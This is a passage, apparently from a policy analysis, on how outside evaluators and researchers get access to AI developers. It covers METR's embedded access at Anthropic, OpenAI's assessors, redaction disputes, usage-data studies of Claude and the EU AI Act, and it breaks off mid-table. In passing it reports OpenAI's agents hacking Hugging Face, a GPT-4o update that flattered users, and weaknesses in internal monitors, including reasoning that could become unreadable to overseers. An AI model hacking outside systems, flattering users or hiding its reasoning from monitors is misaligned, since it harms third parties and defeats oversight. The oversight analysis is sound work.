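|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one outside researcher | API credits, a fellowship, many MATS mentors, money for outside evaluations |
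| DeepSeek | Frontier model's weights public | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of a less capable model public | Many MATS mentors |
| Meta | Frontier model's weights public | None found |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning open to the public | API credits, one MATS mentor, the 2023 Fast Grants |
| xAI | Weights of an older, less capable model public | None found |
| Zhipu AI | Frontier model's weights public | None found |

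Companies that kept their best models closed were more likely to support outside researchers directly. The institute found no money or mentoring from the three companies that published the weights of their frontier models. But a safety researcher with enough compute might learn more from those weights than from $1,000 of credit. The table also leaves out the AI Safety Fund, so it slightly understates Google's support.

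The comparison is more than a year old, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines have since added the largest offers to individual researchers described here. Thinking Machines' offer is an exception to the pattern in the table because it combines public weights with credits to study them. Neither offer supports much governance research.

| Programme | Support | Latest known status | Could governance or strategy research qualify? |
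|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus accounts for up to a year | Round opening 23 November 2026 | Only through an eligible field or as a collaborator |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credit | Running in 2025 | Governance, if framed as safety research |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 of API credit, sometimes more | Running in 2025 | Governance, if framed as safety research |
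| OpenAI early access for safety testing | Use of unreleased models | Closed January 2025 | Unlikely |
| Thinking Machines Safety Research Grants | Up to $50,000 of fine-tuning credit | Deadline passed in September 2026 | Studies of risk, but probably not strategy |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million in total | Launched in 2023 | No |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in total | First grants in 2024 | Unlikely |

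This is roughly what the incentive argument predicts, though developers do sometimes pay for outside research on social questions. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has pledged $2 million for work on AI and child safety. AI companies face strong public pressure over child safety, so this exception fits the argument fairly well.

OpenAI could do more at little cost. If it reserved 1% of the 50,000 new grants for law, the social sciences and philosophy, and dropped the requirement to work at a university, 500 teams could have accounts. That is up to 1,500 people, many times the "dozens" who work on AI strategy full time by 80,000 Hours' estimate. At $720 a team, the accounts would be worth $360,000.

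## METR and other evaluators inside AI companies

Credits let researchers run more queries on a model that any customer can use, while third-party evaluators sometimes get access to unreleased models, internal documents and interviews with staff. These evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its risk claims. Developers have a reason to give them access because an outside check reassures governments and customers more than a company's own word does. But developers also have reasons to limit that access, since an evaluator may learn trade secrets or publish bad news.

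### From early testing to embedded evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested GPT-4 and Claude as early as March 2023, when it was still part of another non-profit. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major new models before and after release. OpenAI had already promised the institute early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

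The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. It then tested the released version and found two security flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using.

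METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public gets them. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and testing the finished model before release reveals little about what it did in that time.

METR gained inside access to AI companies in stages. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

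In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood examine its records of the incident. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six, over three visits. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident.

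In September, Amodei proposed permanently placing evaluators inside AI companies, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer and have nearly the same access as employees. At the end of the month, AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four measures but does not describe how it should work.

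### What METR can see at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, says this access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch story, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This could matter as much as the hardware, because newcomers often don't know which documents to ask for.

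METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Customers would object if outsiders read their conversations, and a company needs to talk to its lawyers in private. But without customer data, METR has to study real use indirectly, and without privileged documents it could miss a frank account of what went wrong in an incident.

Architecture may be the most serious omission for safety. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and reading it is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. A new architecture could move more of that reasoning into internal numbers that nobody can read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture might still notice the change from the model's outputs, but would find it harder to explain or predict. Architecture is also among the most valuable things a competitor could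 learn, so Anthropic has good reason to protect it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The right to contest redactions makes METR's reports much more informative. Suppose METR writes 100 reports and 20 contain a seriously bad finding. The company gets 15 of those findings removed, and it also removes genuine trade secrets that matter to the conclusions of eight other reports. If METR can't mention the redactions, 95 reports look clean, and readers can't tell which 15 of them had a bad finding removed. If METR flags every important redaction, readers know that the 72 reports with no flag and no bad finding are clean, and that there is a 65% chance (15 of 23) that a flagged report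 had a bad finding removed.

METR can flag only information it has seen. If the crucial evidence is in a privileged document, METR may not know there is anything to flag.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas banks don't choose their inspectors, who have legal powers to demand documents.

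### The three tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, each with different terms for what evaluators can see and publish.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly | None named |
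| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

Faculty's tier is less clear. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find flaws, and checking whether they behave as intended. By October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty is not in the third tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports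 by new evaluators, which suggests that Faculty will start in the first tier.

Starting new evaluators on stricter terms is reasonable, because an evaluator that hasn't handled secrets before may make mistakes with them. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators move to looser terms, so an evaluator that hopes to move has a reason to avoid annoying the company in its first report, which is the one the company can block.

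### The dispute over publication

Anthropic reached its terms through negotiation, and both it and OpenAI had wanted more control. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in the report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

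The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to watch embedded teams as they worked. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that only new firms needed its approval. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

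These replies leave much of the story unrebutted. Anthropic accepts that it has approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can control what matters in a report without approving every sentence. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such contracts are common in technology, but a broad definition of "confidential" would give the company close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

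OpenAI had published its own principles in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas for testing and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is standard when researchers find a security flaw, since early publication could help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke its own safety rules, because publishing that wouldn't help anyone attack the system.

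METR put forward its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. It said evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had asked in an earlier letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

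Anthropic's terms meet much of this, at least for METR. They came within days of the Reuters story, so public pressure may have helped. However, one source said the talks had changed before the story appeared.

The companies' worry about leaks is at least partly justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies.

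Evaluators may also hold back without anyone telling them to. METR and Redwood let OpenAI comment on a draft of their Hugging Face report, then changed some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information. The two groups stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they said that when drafting and editing the report, they weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if nobody says so, that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

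### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI may have made employees less willing around the start of October, when it dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took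 this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied doing so.

OpenAI says it fired the researchers for mishandling information, not over safety concerns. Its research leaders told Financial Express that the investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes The Wall Street Journal's first report, which said the company had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation.

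Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief METR could easily pass on something the company thinks it never cleared, and managers may be less forgiving if that person has also been criticising them. Mowshowitz says most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them can have seen the evidence.

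Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and METR was among the assessors it announced in November. The two researchers also feared that employees would become afraid to talk, which is harder to check. An employee who had read Korbak's post would probably want written permission before telling METR anything awkward.

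### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November 2026. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones and the assessors' own announcements. METR's main assessment is of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks.

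| Assessor | Subject | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Free to set priorities within that run, with the monitoring assessment agreed only in outline |
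| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

OpenAI says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and snapshots of a model from earlier in training. That is far more than an API customer gets, but less than the "employee level" access Altman promised. OpenAI says METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

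OpenAI's restrictions on talking to employees are particularly tight. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

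Apollo also can't publish something just because an employee said it. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, Apollo can't include the claim in its report. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but a company under pressure could also use it to keep a true but damaging account out.

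Apollo has some protection. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

This improves on the terms OpenAI set over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo will also have much more time,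 with six people working for about 500 days in total over four months, compared with at most 18 working days for the Hugging Face investigation.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow, but says the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which promised less.

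Mowshowitz's view seems about right. Apollo's reports could be very useful even if Apollo has no access to Slack messages, but they will tell readers less about how OpenAI makes decisions than the phrase "embedded assessment" suggests.

### Money and independence

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, including its tests of models and its reviews of companies' own reports, because an evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. It does accept access and free tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

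METR could probably manage without free tokens. At the example prices used earlier, 100 billion tokens would cost about $560,000 if 90% were input. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR said in August 2026 it had raised in six months. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, but some of the new commitments may cover several years, so the $71 million can't be treated as annual income.

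METR depends on AI developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, which it can't buy. Of the 15 evaluations on METR's own list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The three that METR did without the company's involvement all tested Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek or Qwen. A developer that keeps its weights private can deny METR access even if METR takes no money from it, so refusing payment only partly secures METR's independence.

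Faculty has a closer commercial connection to Anthropic. Its owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 that included a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a Faculty report that frightened Claude's customers could hurt Accenture. US rules on auditor independence generally bar accounting firms from direct business relationships with the companies they audit, but no comparable rule applies to Faculty. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and there is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. Readers would still have more reason to trust Faculty's reports if Anthropic gave up its right to approve them.

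Goodfire's position at OpenAI is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Work like this may make models safer, but a company that helps a developer fix its models isn't best placed to tell the public how safe they are.

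OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest with disclosure rules and "cool off" periods, presumably a wait before an assessor can work for a competitor. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so long waiting periods would force it to keep a separate team for each company. That would protect secrets but make it harder for one person to compare how the two companies handle the same risk.

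### What the access has produced

METR published three reviews in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement. On 20 October it reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report. On 22 October METR and Redwood published the summary of their summer work at OpenAI. On 5 November METR reviewed the section on risks from automated AI research from Anthropic's report.

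The clearest result came from OpenAI, where the two researchers found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring that its own staff had missed. This suggests that the outside review did more than provide reassurance. Nobody could have found the weaknesses through a public API, because customers never use the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

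The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports serve a different purpose, which is to let readers know what someone outside the company made of evidence that isn't public. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, and some of its evidence is secret. For its review of the February report, published in May, METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate wherever its conclusions depend on such evidence.

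HeadTopics says a recent outside report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development had raised concern about how close companies were to automating that work. The report was probably METR's November review, which covers the same subject and appeared less than two weeks before the HeadTopics article. If so, METR's access has already produced information about Anthropic that was needed for public debate and that customers couldn't have discovered themselves.

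The new terms explain only some of this. The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced them, so METR had probably done much of the work already, perhaps under older arrangements. Both reviews of the August report also respond to sections that Anthropic wrote. METR can now publish its own findings about the company's incidents and practices. A report on a problem that Anthropic hadn't raised first would be a better test of METR's independence.

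### Whose questions evaluators answer

Embedded evaluation is designed to assess a developer's risks. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators, and all the work the two companies have announced concerns what their models might do and whether their safeguards would stop it. Embedded evaluation also helps with some governance research. For example, METR can check whether Anthropic's practices match its stated policies, which someone studying company rules would want to know. METR also publishes comparisons of developers' safety policies and advises governments on risk assessment.

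None of Anthropic's three tiers would fit an economist who wants to study how AI might concentrate power, or the strategy researcher who wants to run the simulation described earlier. Both need plenty of use of the best available model, and some facts about how people and companies use it. They don't need to see training code or internal messages, so giving them company laptops would expose trade secrets for no good reason.

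Embedded evaluators can include a few of those facts in their public reports, but they choose their questions with risk in mind. Six METR employees at Anthropic and six Apollo employees at OpenAI already have more to investigate than they can cover, and they would have little reason to spend a week collecting figures for someone else's paper.

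## Outside studies of Claude conversation data

Economists who study AI and jobs need to know what people do with the models, and the developers have the best records. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR had used its records to answer their own questions, without reading any conversations. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says it believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

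### Why usage data matters

The AI Disclosures Project, the group behind Strauss and colleagues' count of papers, argues for this kind of access in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). Developers hold the prompts, the outputs and the records of when safeguards were triggered, while courts and regulators have to judge harm without them. Developers could also spot problems most easily, but they have a commercial reason to play them down.

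The group's main example is a spring 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific test for this behaviour in deployment. But users noticed the flattery and complained, so the example is stronger evidence for monitoring by developers than for giving outsiders the records. Outside access would help more with harms that no single user can see, such as slightly worse financial advice for some groups than for others.

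The group proposes several tiers of access. Researchers in general would get limited samples, approved auditors could run extensive queries, and regulators could get more detail. For high-risk uses, developers would share summaries of system activity, detailed records of inputs, outputs and safety interventions, and documentation of each model version. Companies and researchers who took part in good faith would get some legal protection.

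For now, most outsiders have to choose between developers' own reports and public collections of chats. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying of the reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Researchers can read every conversation in a public collection such as WildChat, but such collections overrepresent casual and creative chats.

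### How Anthropic Insights works

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which Anthropic's own researchers also use. An outside researcher writes a question, such as "Does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the question is multiple choice, the system counts the answers.

If a researcher's question is open-ended, Claude writes a sentence about each conversation, software groups similar sentences, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, and Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions. The researcher receives the descriptions, the counts, and tables showing how answers to different questions are related.

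Each team first tried its questions on WildChat and could then revise them one last time. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions before the full run. Afterwards, each team had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

Each team had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from people on Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers. This is a serious gap for research on jobs, because a company that automates part of its work will often do it through a business account or the API.

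### Stanford: what people bring to Claude

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where the collaboration breaks down. Claude sorted each task into one of four tiers by how hard the result would be to undo, who else would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. It rated 20% of tasks as ephemeral, 24% as operational, 44% as consequential and 12% as high-stakes.

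Anthropic's announcement says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but that figure leaves out the 34% of conversations that had no actionable task. The table gives some of the study's main figures as shares of all 249,834 conversations.

| Finding | As reported | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The task is consequential or high-stakes | 56% of conversations with a task | 37% |
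| The task is high-stakes | 12% of conversations with a task | 8% |
| Claude actively teaches | 67% of conversations in which the user tries to learn | 47% |
| The person leads and Claude assists | 72% of classified conversations | 71% |
| Something slows the user down | 49.7% of all conversations | 50% |

"Consequential" is also a fairly low bar, since its examples include a client email that needs careful wording. High-stakes tasks include regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability, so someone deciding whether to regulate AI legal advice should care more about the 8% figure for those tasks. When asked a separate yes-or-no question, Claude classified 7.8% of all conversations as high-stakes. The close match is mildly reassuring, though both answers came from Claude.

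High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. People used Claude's answer unchanged in 13% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 21% of ephemeral ones. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people engage more as the stakes rise. But about 24% of legal and financial tasks were high-stakes, more than in any other field, and legal questions may take longer to discuss whatever the stakes. Comparing legal conversations at different levels of stakes would help test this, which is much easier with individual records than with summary tables.

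The finding that people usually lead partly reflects the study's focus on chat, where nothing happens until someone types. The sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork, which can carry out long tasks with less direction. Even in chat, Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 59% of conversations about making presentations.

The most common cause of trouble in a conversation was a vague request that Claude misread, which accounted for 42% of cases. Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of troubled conversations. Those who challenged Claude's reasoning got a productive outcome 82% of the time, but they may have been the users who knew the subject best.

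The team also compared 19 countries. Claude taught at similar rates in all of them, but users asked for explanations more often in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI (a correlation of 0.54). This is an interesting lead for education policy, but 19 countries are too few to show why the difference exists.

### Oxford and METR: early results

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic, users tended to have positive feelings when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The team also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment were similar to those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

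These early results don't show that Claude's behaviour caused the users' feelings, since a cheerful user may also bring out a warmer reply. Claude also judged both the behaviour and the feelings from the same text. If it tends to describe a friendly exchange as warm on both sides, the two will correlate whatever the user felt.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save and how that changes from one model generation to the next. It has measured how much AI helps through experiments in which developers do some tasks without it, but these cost more as developers give up more by working without AI. In a February update on this research, METR (2026) listed records of real use as one alternative. For the pilot, Anthropic chose a period that included a model release and sampled Claude Code users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

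METR had already tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it took a model's estimate of how long each task would have taken without AI and divided it by the time people spent on the task. The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on true uplift, because people choose tasks that suit AI and do some work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

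In the pilot, newer models appeared to save significantly more time than older ones. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 30 with an old model and 20 with a new one. If Claude estimates the time without AI at 120 minutes, the old model seems to give an uplift of four and the new one an uplift of six, when the true figures are two and three.

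This error doesn't affect the comparison between the models, because the new one is 1.5 times as fast with or without it. The comparison would be wrong if people gave the new model harder tasks and Claude overestimated those by more. METR and Oxford are still working on their full write-ups, so outsiders can't yet check how they handle such problems.

### Whether Claude can classify conversations

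Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations they had labelled by hand. Claude's answers at first matched their labels only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the questions until Claude got all ten right. The improvement shows that wording matters a great deal, but the final score is a weak test because the team tuned the questions on the same conversations. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

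A large sample doesn't correct classification errors. With 250,000 conversations, random sampling error is at most about 0.2 percentage points, but classification errors can be far larger. If 5% of conversations are high-stakes, and Claude flags 90% of those but also 10% of the rest, it would flag 14% of all conversations, and about two thirds of those flags would be wrong.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) openly acknowledges these weaknesses. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault anyway. The instructions for naming groups also encourage it to point out harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". An earlier check found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but it covered only topics. Nobody ran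 a similar check on judgements about emotions or Claude's behaviour, which leaves the Oxford study the least well supported.

Anthropic's researchers revise badly worded questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and Anthropic removed all the results from one Oxford question.

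Claude's classifications are probably good enough to show that legal and financial tasks carry higher stakes than coursework, provided its errors are similar for both groups. They are much less reliable for exact percentages, so a law that depended on the difference between 5% and 14% would need better evidence.

### What Anthropic controlled

Anthropic picked the three teams without an open competition. It says it wanted expertise it lacked, from groups it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough pilot. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but a critic of the company with no contacts there had no way to apply. Anthropic has since published a form for researchers who want access, though it hasn't decided whether it can expand the programme.

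The teams chose their own questions, and Anthropic helped put them into a form the system could run. Anthropic also paid for the runs and, where necessary, for API credits to test questions on WildChat. The Stanford team also had a grant from Stanford.

The contracts let Anthropic review the drafts on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The teams were otherwise free to publish, explicitly including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked for some corrections, which it says concerned how the drafts described the system's methods.

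These terms are better than those of some embedded evaluators, who need a developer's approval to publish. "Confidential information" and "research accuracy" could still be interpreted broadly in a dispute. None of the early results would have given Anthropic much reason to invoke either phrase, whereas a finding that Claude often gave dangerous medical advice might.

Anthropic also removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the group descriptions in each study, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations. It says it withheld only descriptions of how users got around safeguards, and that it told the teams why. Shao and colleagues instead write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Even if they are right, their main percentages would change by less than five points, but the removed conversations could be the ones that matter most to someone studying misuse.

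### Privacy and replication

Anthropic gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. The lab identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

This will protect people better but hide rare uses of Claude. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of this size, so a minimum of 50 users would remove it from the results. Rare problems, such as a chatbot encouraging someone in a crisis to harm themselves, are often the ones regulators most want to know about.

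Anthropic has published the results that each team received. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the privacy company Captain Compliance, counts 2,077 rows in them. Anyone can use these rows to check the teams' arithmetic or draw different conclusions, but nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations, correct a label or try another wording.

A second team couldn't easily repeat a study on the same sample either. Anthropic argues that combining results from different studies won't help anyone identify a user, because each study has its own sample and period. It says it would have to reconsider if several studies shared a sample. Using a new sample would be safer for users, but if the result changed, nobody could be sure whether the cause was the wording, the model or a change in how people use Claude.

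METR's project offers a partial check because Anthropic's economists were working on a similar question. Their paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If the two teams' findings agree, that will be some evidence that neither made a careless mistake, but both depend on data from the same company. A stronger check would be for OpenAI or Google to run Stanford's published questions on their own users' chats.

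*SHIP* (2026) presents a way to extract patterns from chats with stronger privacy protection. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the results. The AI Disclosures Project wants the same protection for the activity summaries in its proposal. Differential privacy could make it safer for developers to share results with many more teams, but it wouldn't make Claude's labels more accurate.

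Someone has to read conversations to check the labels. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had chosen to sell to an outside company, with direct identifiers removed. People who sell their chats may not be typical users, so this is a poor way to measure how common something is. But Anthropic could pay a few thousand Claude users to share their chats and let outside teams test their questions on those instead of on WildChat. The teams could then estimate how often Claude mislabels a conversation and correct their percentages, without anyone reading the other 250,000 conversations.

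## Legal rights to access and protection for independent testing

Anthropic could have refused to let any of the three teams study its usage data, and nothing obliges it to let others do so. A legal right to access would be more dependable. The European Union has come closest to creating one, but only for people who test models for serious risks. Researchers with ordinary accounts already have access, but a company may ban or sue them for testing its model in ways its terms forbid.

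### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are among the most capable and could do widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

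The Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf, but it doesn't oblige developers to let independent researchers test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these rules.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further on outside testing, but it is voluntary. A developer can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing means more than a promise in a blog post, because a signatory relies on the Code to satisfy its regulator. But a company that never signed doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the Code.

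The Code provides for outside evaluators at two stages.

| | Full risk assessment, mainly before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
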